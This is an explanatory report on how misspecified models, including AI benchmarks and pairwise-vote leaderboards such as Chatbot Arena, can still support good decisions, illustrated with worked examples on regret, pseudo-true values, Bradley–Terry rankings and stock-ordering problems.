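# Misspecified models as decision tools: when a model that is wrong in its details still ranks AI systems correctly

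## What does it mean for a wrong model to be useful?

A model is a simplified description of part of the world that people use to predict or to choose. Forecasters use models to issue storm warnings, and banks use them to decide whom to lend to. Statisticians call a family of models misspecified when none of its members matches the process that produces the data. For example, the family of straight lines is misspecified when the true relationship is curved, because no choice of slope and intercept will make a line bend.

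People often use misspecified models to make choices, and much of AI evaluation relies on them. A company that wants an assistant for its customers cannot test forty systems on those customers for a year each. Instead, it looks up scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and buys a system near the top of the list. The purchase may still be a good one even though the test tasks differ from the customers' tasks.

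In machine learning, "model" also means the trained program itself, as in "language model". To avoid confusion, this report calls the program an AI system, or a candidate when it is one of several to choose among, and keeps "model" for the simplified description. The benchmark is then a model of the real conditions of use, which are the target.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) questions an assumption that formal work on decisions often takes from Abraham Wald's 1950 book, that the correct model is among those the decision-maker has written down. If the assumption holds, enough data will usually identify the correct model and lead to a good decision. Otherwise the decision-maker will end up with a wrong model, and the decision based on it may or may not be good.

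### Useful for what?

The statistician George Box said that "all models are wrong but some are useful." In *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), the SAS statistician Rick Wicklin traces the first half of the remark to a 1976 paper and the whole to a talk in April 1978. The printed version of the talk, Box's *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979), uses the remark as a section heading and gives the ideal gas law as an example. The law, PV = RT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is often close, and its form comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box saw no need to ask whether such a law is true, only whether it is "illuminating and useful".

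Box also did not think that a modeller could escape being wrong by adding detail. Suppose a model assumes that errors follow the bell curve. A critic objects that large errors may be more common than the curve implies, so the modeller adds a parameter. The errors may also lean to one side, which requires another parameter, and each error may depend on the one before. The list has no end, so every modeller stops somewhere with a wrong model. Box's 1976 paper advises modellers to decide where to stop by looking for what is "importantly wrong", and not to worry about small faults while large ones remain.

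The motto alone is nearly empty because it gives no way to tell useful models from the rest. David Cox, another British statistician, complained in 1995 that merely saying all models are wrong does not help, because simplification is part of what the word "model" means. Which errors matter depends on what the model is used for, and the motto doesn't specify a use. An engineer can rely on the gas law to calculate the pressure in a tank of nitrogen at room temperature and moderate pressure. The same equation, with the same errors, is no use to a colleague designing a plant to liquefy nitrogen, because under that law no gas ever turns to liquid.

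In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) defines a model as adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Adequacy depends jointly on what the model represents, who uses it, by what method, in what circumstances and for what purpose. Success in one type of use therefore does not guarantee success in another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), the abstract of a conference talk, describes how climate scientists acted on this principle by giving some climate models less weight, or none, in estimates of future warming but not in estimates of some other variables.

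Parker's main case is a computer model of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, which Haasnoot and colleagues built to screen and rank water policies up to the end of the century. They needed roughly accurate consequences for a great many policies, quickly enough to compare them within a five-year planning programme, but they did not need the exact height of every future flood. Nobody could test the predictions directly, since at most one of the climate scenarios will come about. Instead, the team ran the model on past years to see whether it put lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds where serious damage begins, and asked experts whether a change to the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by a plausible amount. Parker remarks that they did not explain why passing these checks should be enough. The same explanation is needed whenever people rank options with a model and cannot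 observe the target.

A less faithful model can be more useful for some purposes. Parker grants that high fidelity is desirable for many scientific purposes, but a faithful model may run too slowly or be too intricate for its users to learn from. When nobody can tell whether a model is good enough for an ambitious purpose, Parker suggests asking whether it is good enough for an easier one that still matters. For a benchmark, the ambitious purpose is to predict how often a system will succeed in real use. An easier one is to tell which of two systems will succeed more often.

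### A benchmark is a model of use

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a statement of what to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric that turns answers into scores, and a public leaderboard. For the buyer of an AI system, the evaluation data represent the tasks users will bring, and the metric represents how those users would judge success. The benchmark is therefore a model of how the system will be used, and its mix of tasks or its grading can be wrong.

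Benchmarks differ in their mix of subjects more than their names suggest. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 test items from 54 benchmarks, labeled by subject and skill. People cite both Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two AI systems, and MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, as measures of general ability. Questions on the humanities and social sciences make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena but more than half of MMLU. In KMMLU, the Korean counterpart of MMLU, 76.1% of the questions concern science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A gap between a system's English and Korean scores may thus come mostly from the subjects rather than the language.

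A grade can also fail to reflect how well a program does its task. In the ImageNet challenge, programs named the object in a photograph and were marked correct if any of their five guesses matched the official label. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a picture of a miniature schnauzer sitting in a street. A program that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks. One that guesses two other schnauzer breeds, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, though its guesses are far more sensible.

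A longer test fixes neither fault. If the evaluation data are independent of the system under test, drawn at random from one source and numerous enough, the score will be close to the system's average performance on tasks from that source. This removes the effect of chance in choosing the tasks, which can be considerable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, researchers redrew the evaluation data at random many times, and for school grades the winner changed in more than half of the draws. But if the mix of tasks is wrong, adding more tasks from it only gives a more precise estimate of performance on that mix.

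### Four systems and two mixes

Suppose a buyer is choosing among four AI systems, A to D, and tasks are either easy or hard. Easy tasks make up 80% of the benchmark but only 30% of real use. The grading is perfect, and for each kind of task, a system has the same success rate on the benchmark as in real use, so the mix of tasks is the only thing wrong with the benchmark.

| Candidate | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Benchmark score (80% easy) | Success in real use (30% easy) |
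|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.495 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.605 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each score is a weighted average. A scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82 on the benchmark and 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.495 in real use. An evaluator could instead allow for any share of easy tasks from 60% to 90%, but that family of models would still be misspecified, because the true share, 30%, is outside that range.

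A buyer who follows the leaderboard chooses A, but B is the best candidate for the job. The regret of this decision is how much worse the chosen candidate does on the target than the best one available. Here it is 0.605 − 0.495 = 0.11, or eleven more failures in every hundred tasks. Regret differs from the model's error. The benchmark overstates A's success by 0.325, but if A had been the best candidate in real use, the regret would have been zero.

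The benchmark looks better when the candidates are compared in pairs. Its order is A, B, C, D and the order in real use is B, D, A, C, so three of the six pairs are in the same order in both. In two of those pairs, B over D and A over C, the margin, meaning the true difference in performance on the target, is only 0.005. In the third, B beats C by 0.115 and is better at both easy and hard tasks, so no mix of those tasks could reverse their order.

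D shows that a candidate can have an accurate score and still be ranked wrongly. Its benchmark score is exactly right because D does equally well on both kinds of task. Yet D comes last on the benchmark and second in real use, because the benchmark inflates the scores of other candidates. Conversely, a benchmark that overstated every candidate's score by 0.2 would still rank them correctly.

Something close to this happened with ImageNet. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected a new set of pictures using the original method. Programs did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the ranking held. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, cites the same experiment as proof that ranks fall when the data shift a little, but it was the scores that fell. The paper argues more convincingly that someone about to deploy a system should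 care less about its average score than about whether the ranking carries over.

A benchmark's ranking of systems does not always hold in deployment or on downstream tasks. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) cites several studies in which benchmark leaders did worse in deployment, contrary to the usual assumption that the top scorer on a test of language understanding is the best system for understanding language. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared rankings on tests of common sense with rankings on the downstream tasks that those tests should help predict. Language models typically moved six or seven places between the two rankings. The families tested included Pythia, OPT and Qwen 2.5, all released between 2022 and 2024, so the shift may differ in size for current systems.

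BenchHub provides a real counterpart to the four candidates. Among 15 openly available language models, 29.5% of all pairs ranked in the opposite order on science questions and on art and sports questions. BenchHub also includes a test for a hypothetical legal chatbot, made up of legal questions that require reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-Next-80B came first and Qwen3-30B second on a general test balanced across subjects, but they swapped places on the legal test. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the same system came first on both the general and the tailored test, so the wrong mix of questions did not change the first choice. The tailored tests model actual use more closely, but they are still benchmarks. Their results show that the choice can depend on the mix of questions, but not which system a law firm would be happier with.

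### Two questions in one

Part of the question is whether a model that supports one decision also supports another. The four candidates give some reason to doubt that it does. A buyer who must pick one of the four and follows the benchmark has a regret of 0.11. The regret is zero if only B and C are for sale, or if the buyer tests the benchmark's top two, A and B, under real conditions and keeps the better one. But if the buyer rejects any system with a success rate below 0.75, A and B both pass on the benchmark, although no candidate comes near that rate in real use. The target matters as much as the form of the decision. For a firm where 90% of tasks are easy, A is the best choice, with a success rate of 0.885 against 0.815 for B.

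The other question is whether evaluating AI systems is just one more decision. On one view it is, because people evaluate in order to choose, so a benchmark is good for evaluation to the extent that choices made with it have low regret. Freiesleben and Zezulka instead treat interpreting a score and deciding by it as separate inferences with separate conditions. Even when the interpretation is sound, a decision rule must also reflect what the outcomes are worth, be fair to different groups of people and have no bad side effects on the wider system. A score that is unfit for some decision can still measure what people take it to measure.

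Parker's definition includes a user and a goal, and the makers of the Rhine model knew both. But researchers mostly work with benchmarks they did not build, as Freiesleben and Zezulka observe, and the builders cannot foresee every purpose the scores will serve. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises a related objection to Parker's approach, using a case from the study of microbes to argue that adequacy for a purpose can be a poor tool for judging data when some people generate the data and others use them. If this also applies to benchmarks, a published evaluation needs more than a record of serving one buyer well.

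A useful model also has to rank candidates that did not exist when its track record was established. Suppose a firm has only compared B with C, and the benchmark has always ranked them correctly. A vendor then releases E, which succeeds on 0.99 of the easy tasks and 0.20 of the hard ones. E scores 0.832 on the benchmark, the highest of the three, but only 0.437 in real use, the lowest. A firm that switches to E has a regret of 0.168, and its experience with B and C would not have warned it.

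## What does a wrong model converge to when it is fitted to data?

Suppose the buyer choosing among systems A to D records which of the firm's tasks are easy. A planning tool uses the records to estimate the share of easy tasks and recommend a system. The true share is 30%, but the tool's designers allowed only for shares from 60% to 90%. As the buyer adds records, the estimate will settle at 60%, the permitted value closest to the true share.

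Statisticians call such a limit the pseudo-true value. It is the parameter value that a misspecified model approaches as data grow, and "closest" has an exact meaning. Most people fit models by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. The limit is then the value that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model. If p(x) is the true probability of an outcome x and q(x) is the probability under the model, the divergence is

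D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

The divergence D is the average logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's true probability and its probability under the model, with each outcome weighted by its true probability. It is zero only if the two distributions agree, and it is large when the model gives a common outcome a probability near zero. Since the true probabilities don't depend on the parameter, minimising D is equivalent to maximising the average log-probability of the data under the model, which is what maximum likelihood does in a large sample.

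For the planning tool, D = 0.3 log(0.3/q) + 0.7 log(0.7/(1 − q)), where q is the assumed share of easy tasks. With natural logarithms, D is 1.03 at q = 0.9, 0.58 at q = 0.8 and 0.18 at q = 0.6, so the estimate converges to 0.6, which gives the smallest D of the three.

The recommendation may still be right. If 60% of tasks were easy, B would succeed on 71% of them all and A on 69%, so the tool recommends B, which is the best system in real use, and the regret is zero. If the designers had allowed only estimates from 70% to 90%, the estimate would settle at 70%. The tool would then recommend A, with a predicted success rate of 75.5% against 74.5% for B, and the buyer's regret would be 0.11. Any estimate between about 29% and 67% leads to B. A plug-in decision, which means fitting a model and then choosing what would be best if the fitted model were true, is therefore correct here as long as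 the estimate falls in that range, even if it is inaccurate.

### What the sandwich formula corrects

The statistician Peter Huber proved in 1967 that maximum likelihood estimates converge in this way under a false model. The economist Halbert White developed the result for econometrics in 1982, and many researchers now use the "sandwich" standard errors that he discussed. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. The usual formula assumes that the model correctly describes the noise in the data, while the sandwich formula estimates the noise from the data. For n observations, it gives the variance of the estimate as H⁻¹VH⁻¹/n, where H is the average curvature of the log-likelihood and V is the variance of its slope. The name comes from the two H⁻¹ terms on either side of V. If the model is correct, H equals V and the formula reduces to the usual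 H⁻¹/n.

Suppose 100 people rate an AI system, and the model assumes that the ratings have a variance of 1 when the real variance is 4. The usual standard error of the average is 1/√100 = 0.1. The sandwich formula gives 0.2, which is correct. But if all the raters were programmers and the buyer's staff are nurses, the formula still gives 0.2. It measures how much the estimate varies around the pseudo-true value, which here is the average rating among programmers, and doesn't include the difference between that value and the average rating nurses would give.

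The pseudo-true value also depends on the fitting criterion. Suppose one system finishes nine tasks in ten in 2 minutes and needs 62 minutes for the tenth, while another always takes 5 minutes. A crude model gives each system a single typical time. Fitting it by minimising squared errors gives the means, 8 and 5 minutes, and ranks the second system first. Minimising absolute errors gives the medians, 2 and 5 minutes, and reverses the ranking. Both are maximum likelihood fits, but one assumes bell-curve errors and the other assumes a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails. The two rankings will still disagree however much data is collected, and whether the mean or the median is the better guide depends on the decision.

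### Three candidates in a cycle

How people gather the data also matters, as ratings from pairwise votes show. The Bradley–Terry model (1952) gives each candidate one score s and sets the probability that A beats B at 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). A's odds against C are therefore A's odds against B times B's odds against C. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) points out that n candidates form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own win rate, and that the model describes them all with n − 1 free parameters. For 129 AI systems, that is 128 parameters for 8,256 win rates.

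If system A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce these win rates. The model is therefore misspecified, and the order it fits depends on how often each pair was compared.

| Matches in the data | Fitted order | Fitted win rate | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | A, B, C | A beats C 69% | 40% |
| B–C and C–A only | B, C, A | B beats A 69% | 40% |
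| C–A and A–B only | C, A, B | C beats B 69% | 40% |
| All three pairs equally often | three-way tie | 50% for every pair | 60% or 40% |

A win rate of 60% means odds of 3 to 2. If A beats B at those odds and B beats C at the same odds, the model predicts that A beats C at odds of 9 to 4, or 69% of the time, even if A and C never met in the data. If all candidates are paired equally often and each wins half of its matches, the model rates them as tied, because maximum likelihood matches each candidate's predicted number of wins to its actual number.

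A slight imbalance in the pairings can produce the same order as a more lopsided one. If A–B and B–C matches are equally common and C–A matches are slightly rarer, the fitted order is A, B, C, though with smaller gaps between the scores. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with players who each stick to rock, paper or scissors. If rock meets scissors most often and the other two pairings are equally common, rock comes first in what the paper calls an "illusory ranking".

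### Chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks AI systems by Bradley–Terry scores fitted to its users' votes, without assuming that the model is true. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, define a system's score as the value that minimises the expected log loss, which makes it a pseudo-true value by definition, and they use sandwich intervals. The site shows some pairs more often than others to save votes, so the paper weights each vote by one over the probability of showing that pair. The scores then estimate what the model would converge to if all pairs were equally common.

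This makes the pseudo-true value definite, but that value still depends on which candidates are included. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that with uniform pairings, the fitted model ranks candidates by average win rate. Suppose we add a copy of B to the three tied candidates. A now has two opponents it usually beats, so its average win rate rises to 53%, while B and its copy stay at 50% and C falls to 47%. A now ranks first, although no candidate's answers have changed. The paper also shows that with uneven pairings, the fitted order can be wrong even if there is a true order in which a better candidate does at least as well against every opponent as a worse one.

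Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and about 1.5 million Arena votes, and rejected it on all eight. They built extra predictors from one half of each dataset and checked whether these improved the fit to the other half, which they should not do if the model is correct. The Arena result is the least decisive, because their standard predictors did not lead to a rejection but a different set did (p = 0.001). Yet Elo, which updates the same kind of rating after each vote, predicted Arena votes slightly better than a method that estimated every pair's win rate separately (average log loss 0.6607 versus 0.6619). A wrong model with few parameters can predict better than a flexible one that has too little data on each pair.

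*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 1.8 million Arena votes, those between close relatives were more one-sided than the statistical model's scores imply. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the statistical model predicts for two versions of the same system, and 1.26 times as large for two sizes of one generation. One explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so those details decide the vote.

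When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for family ties between systems, the ranking barely changed. No system moved more than three places, and the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.9999, where 1 means identical orders. The ties had little effect on the scores because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated systems. Ignoring them matters more for the odds between siblings, which a laboratory needs when it asks whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes gave a sibling pair's win rate to within 3 percentage points. With votes against other opponents, an error of 2.5 points remained however many the researchers added.

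First place can still depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* presents a method for finding the few votes that most affect a ranking, and reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the leader on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, because the method selects the votes for their effect, but it is a reason not to read much into a narrow lead.

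### Should one act on the pseudo-true value?

White wrote that the limit of the estimate "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest." Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, quote this remark and ask when a rational decision-maker would still act on the limit. They assume the decision-maker knows the distribution of the data exactly, which removes sampling error, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the model.

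Suppose a model relates k known quantities Y to p unknowns θ by Y = Xθ, where X is known and k is larger than p. In truth Y = Xθ + η, and η is the misspecification. For example, suppose B leads A by 2, 4 and 9 points on three benchmarks, each with a practically unlimited number of tasks. The buyer wants to know the lead in real use, θ, and the model treats all three benchmarks as measures of it. The three leads differ, so the model must be wrong. Least squares with equal weights gives a pseudo-true value of 5, and the squared misfits add up to J = 9 + 1 + 16 = 26.

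Suppose the true lead is 1. The benchmarks are then too high by 1, 3 and 8 points, an average of 4. This shared error moves the pseudo-true value from 1 to 5. The data cannot reveal it, because J measures only how far the benchmarks disagree, and an error they all share adds nothing to that.

Andrews and colleagues consider Bayesian decision-makers, who start with a prior, a probability distribution over what might be true, and update it on the data. They first ask when the fitting criterion, here the sum of squared misfits, contains all the information in the data that is relevant to such a person. Given some regularity conditions and a prior under which the model is right on average, the prior must make errors of the same overall size equally likely in every direction. In the example, a shared error of 4 points on all three benchmarks is then as likely as any pattern of disagreement with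 the same sum of squares.

Beliefs concentrate on the pseudo-true value if the prior also makes misspecification vanishingly small and has thin tails, as the bell curve does. Suppose each benchmark's error has a bell-curve prior with variance c, and the buyer has no prior opinion about the lead, θ. After seeing the scores, the buyer's belief about θ is a bell curve with mean 5 and variance c/3. As c shrinks towards zero, the buyer becomes certain that the lead is exactly 5, even though the benchmarks disagree by up to 7 points, which the prior had made almost impossible. With thin tails, larger errors are so much less probable that the buyer assumes as little error as the data allow, and only θ = 5 minimises the total squared error. Under some conditions on the losses, the best decision then approaches the plug-in decision.

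This justification is fragile. Suppose the buyer gives a one-in-a-million chance to another prior that allows errors of any size. If the benchmarks disagree and c is small enough, the scores are so improbable under the original prior that the buyer shifts almost all belief to the alternative. In the limit, the buyer reasons from the alternative alone. Heavier tails have a similar effect even without the alternative. The buyer remains uncertain about θ, and a larger J increases that uncertainty. Andrews and colleagues conclude that pseudo-true values matter for decisions only in special cases.

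They still report the estimate, with an interval around it whose half-width is √(J/(k − p)) × σ × t, where σ reflects how precisely the fitting criterion determines θ and t comes from Student's t distribution with k − p degrees of freedom. For the three benchmarks, σ is 1/√3 and the 95% interval is 5 ± 9.0, so the buyer cannot tell which system is better. If the benchmarks had given leads of 4, 5 and 6, J would be 2 and the interval 5 ± 2.5. Another method fixes a maximum for the total squared error in advance and keeps every θ within it, but that interval shrinks as the evidence against the model grows, when it should widen. With a maximum of 27, it is 5 ± 2.9 for leads of 4, 5 and 6, and only 5 ± 0.6 for the original three benchmarks, which disagree more.

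The wider intervals are guaranteed to be right on average, in the sense that anyone whose prior meets the conditions expects, before seeing the data, that a 95% interval will contain the true value with probability 95%. This holds however wrong the model is, but it requires the condition on directions, which is hard to accept for benchmarks. A buyer who suspects that all three benchmarks have too many easy tasks believes that their errors lean the same way, so for that buyer the interval is too narrow. With a single benchmark, k equals p, and there is no disagreement between benchmarks from which to calculate an interval.

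### Judging a rule outside its model

The economist Charles Manski objects to plug-in decisions on broader grounds. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, calls them as-if optimization and distinguishes the model space, the possibilities the model allows, from the state space, all the possibilities the decision-maker takes seriously. The usual defence of plug-in decisions, that the estimate approaches the truth as data grow if the model is correct, covers only the model space. Manski would judge a decision rule by how well it performs in every state in the state space, whatever model inspired it. Box's remark about useful models then becomes testable, because a model is useful for a given decision if the rule based on it performs acceptably well across all those states.

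Manski illustrates the difference with missing data. Suppose a firm wants to predict an AI system's success rate, but users leave 20% of sessions ungraded. Under a common model, ungraded sessions succeed as often as graded ones, so the firm reports the success rate among graded sessions. If every graded session succeeded, it reports 100%. But the ungraded sessions might all have failed, which would make the true rate 80%. A firm that makes no assumption about the ungraded sessions knows only that the rate is between 80% and 100%. It can report the midpoint, 90%, and be wrong by at most 10 percentage points instead of 20. If regret is the squared error of the prediction, as in Manski's analysis, the largest possible regret in a large sample is 0.04 for the model-based rule and 0.01 for the midpoint.

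Some plug-in decisions do well when judged by their largest expected regret. Manski describes a randomised trial of two treatments, with 145 subjects for each and no prior knowledge of their success rates. Choosing the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial treats the sample as the whole population, yet its largest expected regret is only 0.01. A conventional 5% significance test, which keeps the old treatment unless the new one is clearly better, has a largest expected regret of 0.05. The same arithmetic applies to two AI systems tried on randomly assigned tasks.

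The difficulty is deciding which states to treat as possible. In the cycle, suppose a buyer must choose between A and C after seeing only A–B and B–C votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A beats C 69% of the time, so choosing A carries no regret. If the buyer allows every possible win rate between A and C, the votes don't help, because either choice could have the largest possible regret. If the buyer instead thinks A's win rate against C is between 35% and 75%, the largest regret, measured in shares of the vote, is 0.30 for choosing A and 0.50 for choosing C. A buyer who wants to minimize the largest regret still picks A, as under the Bradley–Terry model, but now has a reason to pay for a few hundred direct votes between A and C before choosing.

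## Does a model that serves one decision serve another?

The planning tool in the previous section overestimated the share of easy tasks and still recommended B, the best system. Suppose the buyer asks whether B should replace a team of people who succeed on 65% of the tasks. Using the same estimate, the tool predicts that B will succeed on 71%, so the buyer replaces the team. B actually succeeds on 60.5%, which means it fails on 4.5 more tasks per hundred than the team did. The estimate was good enough for choosing among the four systems but not for comparing one of them with a fixed standard.

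The tool's designers fitted the share by maximum likelihood, with no decision in mind. They could have chosen the share that led to the best purchases on the buyer's records, or done without the model. The best approach depends on how wrong the model is, and fitting a model to one decision can make it worse for another.

### Three ways to use the same data

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to choose an action whose cost depends on something random, such as demand for a product. The plug-in approach (estimate-then-optimize) fits a model by maximum likelihood and takes the action the model recommends. The integrated approach (integrated estimation-optimization) also takes the model's recommended action, but it picks the parameter value whose recommended action would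 have cost least on the past data. The model-free approach (sample average approximation) takes whichever action would have cost least on the past data, without using a model.

If the model is misspecified, the model-free approach does best in the long run. Under some technical conditions, its regret goes to zero as data accumulate. The regret of the integrated approach goes to that of the best action the model can recommend. The plug-in approach ends up with the action the model recommends at the pseudo-true value. The integrated approach could also have chosen that action, so the plug-in approach can at best tie with the integrated approach.

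The integrated approach may also fail. If the planning tool allows only shares of easy tasks from 70% to 90%, it will recommend A however the share is chosen. A buyer who tries all four systems on the recorded tasks and counts the successes will find B without any model.

The order reverses when the model is correct and data are ample. All three regrets then go to zero, but Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that in large samples the plug-in approach is the least likely to exceed any given regret and the model-free approach the most likely, though ties are possible. The cost curve is almost flat near the best action, so regret is roughly proportional to the square of the estimation error. Maximum likelihood has the lowest variance a well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples when the model is correct.

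The model-free approach also has trouble when the action should depend on circumstances. Suppose a shop orders stock according to the weather forecast, and no two forecasts are exactly alike. The rule that does best on past data orders exactly what customers wanted on each past day, which gives the shop no basis for choosing tomorrow's order. The shop has to restrict the rules it considers, and a model is one way to do so.

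All three approaches assume that the data come from the conditions in which the decision will take effect. Given only the benchmark results, even the model-free approach would choose A.

### Ordering stock

Elmachtoub and colleagues test their results on the newsvendor problem, a standard problem in operations research in which a shop must order stock before it knows the demand. Suppose each unsold unit costs the shop $1 and each unit of unmet demand costs it $9. The shop plans to order w units and considers one more. If F(w) is the probability that demand is at most w, the extra unit goes unsold with probability F(w), which costs $1, and otherwise prevents a $9 loss. It is worth ordering as long as F(w) is less than 9 × (1 − F(w)), which means F(w) is below 0.9. The best order is therefore the 90% quantile of demand, the level that demand stays below nine times in ten. In general, if each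 unsold unit costs h and each unit of unmet demand costs b, the best order is the quantile at b/(b + h). If the two costs are equal, it is the median.

Suppose demand is uniform between 0 and 100, so its 90% quantile is 90 and its median is 50. The shop wrongly assumes an exponential distribution, in which low demand is the most common and very high demand is rare but always possible. This distribution has one parameter, the mean m, and its quantile at q is −m × ln(1 − q).

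Maximum likelihood sets m to the average demand, 50. When a shortage costs $9 a unit, the shop then orders 50 × 2.303 = 115 units, although demand never exceeds 100. The integrated approach instead sets m to 39.1, which is 10.9 below the true mean but gives the optimal order for this decision, 90 units.

Suppose the shop uses the same fitted model for another product with the same demand, for which an unsold unit and a missing unit each cost $1. It should order the median, 50. The tuned model gives 39.1 × 0.693 = 27 units and the likelihood fit gives 35. The expected cost is $30.2 for the tuned model, $27.4 for the likelihood fit and $25 for the right order, so tuning the model for the first product made it worse for the second.

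| Model of demand | Order when a shortage costs $9 | Expected cost | Order when a shortage costs $1 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, fitted by likelihood (mean 50) | 115 | $65.1 | 35 | $27.4 |
| Exponential, tuned for the $9 product (mean 39.1) | 90 | $45.0 | 27 | $30.2 |
| Exponential, tuned for the $1 product (mean 72.1) | 166 | $116.1 | 50 | $25.0 |
| Bell curve, fitted by likelihood | 87 | $45.5 | 50 | $25.0 |
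| Uniform (the truth) | 90 | $45.0 | 50 | $25.0 |

Tuning for the $1 product does far more damage to the other order, raising it to 166. The likelihood fit is a compromise here, better for each product than the model tuned for the other. By luck, it is almost right for a product whose shortages cost $4 a unit, since its order of 80.5 is close to the best order of 80.

The shop could also tune one mean for both products together. A mean of 39.7 gives the lowest total cost, with orders of 91 and 27.5. This is nearly the mean the shop would choose for the $9 product alone, because near the best orders an error of a given size costs five times as much for that product as for the other. A model tuned for several decisions at once will mostly fit the decision where errors matter most.

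The bell curve is also misspecified, and even gives a 4% chance of negative demand. Fitted by maximum likelihood, without regard to either product, it gives the best order for one product and comes within 3 units of the best order for the other. Changing the model family helped more here than changing the fitting method. But the bell curve also fails if shortages become expensive enough. When each unit short costs $99, the best order is 99 units, and the bell curve gives 117.

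Sampling error also matters when data are limited. Suppose the shop has 100 records of past demand for the $9 product. If demand were exponential with a mean of 50, the plug-in approach would have an expected regret of about $1.33 and the other two about $2.25, compared with an expected cost of $115 for the best order. The integrated and model-free approaches coincide here because each order corresponds to exactly one mean. The plug-in approach does better because it uses every record to estimate the mean, while the other two use the 90% quantile of the data, which depends mostly on the few highest records. With uniform demand, the plug-in regret is about $20 and the regret of the other two about $0.45, so in this example trusting a wrong model costs much more than failing to exploit a correct one.

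Elmachtoub and colleagues found both orderings in simulations with five products and only 10 to 50 records. The simulated demand followed bell curves with the same spread. When the model assumed the right spread, the plug-in approach did best and the model-free approach worst, and when it assumed the wrong spreads, the order reversed. The ranking of the three approaches changed gradually as the assumed spreads moved further from the truth.

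### How wrong, and in what way

The 2023 theorems do not describe that gradual change, because under them the slightest error in the model is enough to reverse the order in the long run. Real models always have some error, so Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, compare the plug-in and integrated approaches for a given number of records, n. They split the regret into a part that remains however large n is, a part that shrinks like 1/√n and a part that shrinks like 1/n. Whatever the model, the integrated approach is at least as good as the plug-in approach on the first two parts, a result they call a "universal double benefit".

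For the $9 product, the lasting part is $20.1 for the plug-in approach and zero for the integrated one. The 1/√n part depends on the slope of the cost curve. At an order of 115, each additional unit adds $1 to the expected cost, so chance errors in the estimated mean directly change the cost. With 100 records, the standard deviation of this effect is about $6.6. At an order of 90, the curve is flat, so an error of 3 units adds only $0.45. The plug-in approach can do better only in the 1/n part. That advantage matters when the model is correct or nearly so, and it makes very large regrets less likely.

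*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studies models that are nearly right. Sampling noise shrinks like 1/√n as the sample size n grows, and the paper assumes that the model's error shrinks too, at an adjustable rate. This assumption is a mathematical device to keep the two comparable, since real models do not improve merely because someone collects more data. If the model's error shrinks faster than the noise, misspecification is mild and the plug-in approach is best. If it shrinks more slowly, misspecification is severe and the model-free approach is best.

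If the error and the noise shrink at the same rate, no approach is always best. The plug-in approach has the most bias and the least variance, the model-free approach has the least bias and the most variance, and the integrated approach is in between on both. In Lan and colleagues' simulations of stock ordering, the integrated approach had the lowest regret in this balanced case for both kinds of error they tried. A real model's error is fixed, so collecting more records moves the problem towards the severe case, and a shop that was right to use the plug-in approach with 20 records may need a different approach with 20,000.

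The kind of error matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues give an example in which the model is a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. The true distribution is a bell curve centred on zero with its height at each point z multiplied by 1 + tz, where t is small. This makes it slightly higher on the right and lower on the left. The result is no longer a bell curve, but it is almost the same as one moved to the right by t, and fitting the mean makes that move. The remaining error is too small, compared with sampling noise, to matter for any decision that meets the paper's smoothness conditions.

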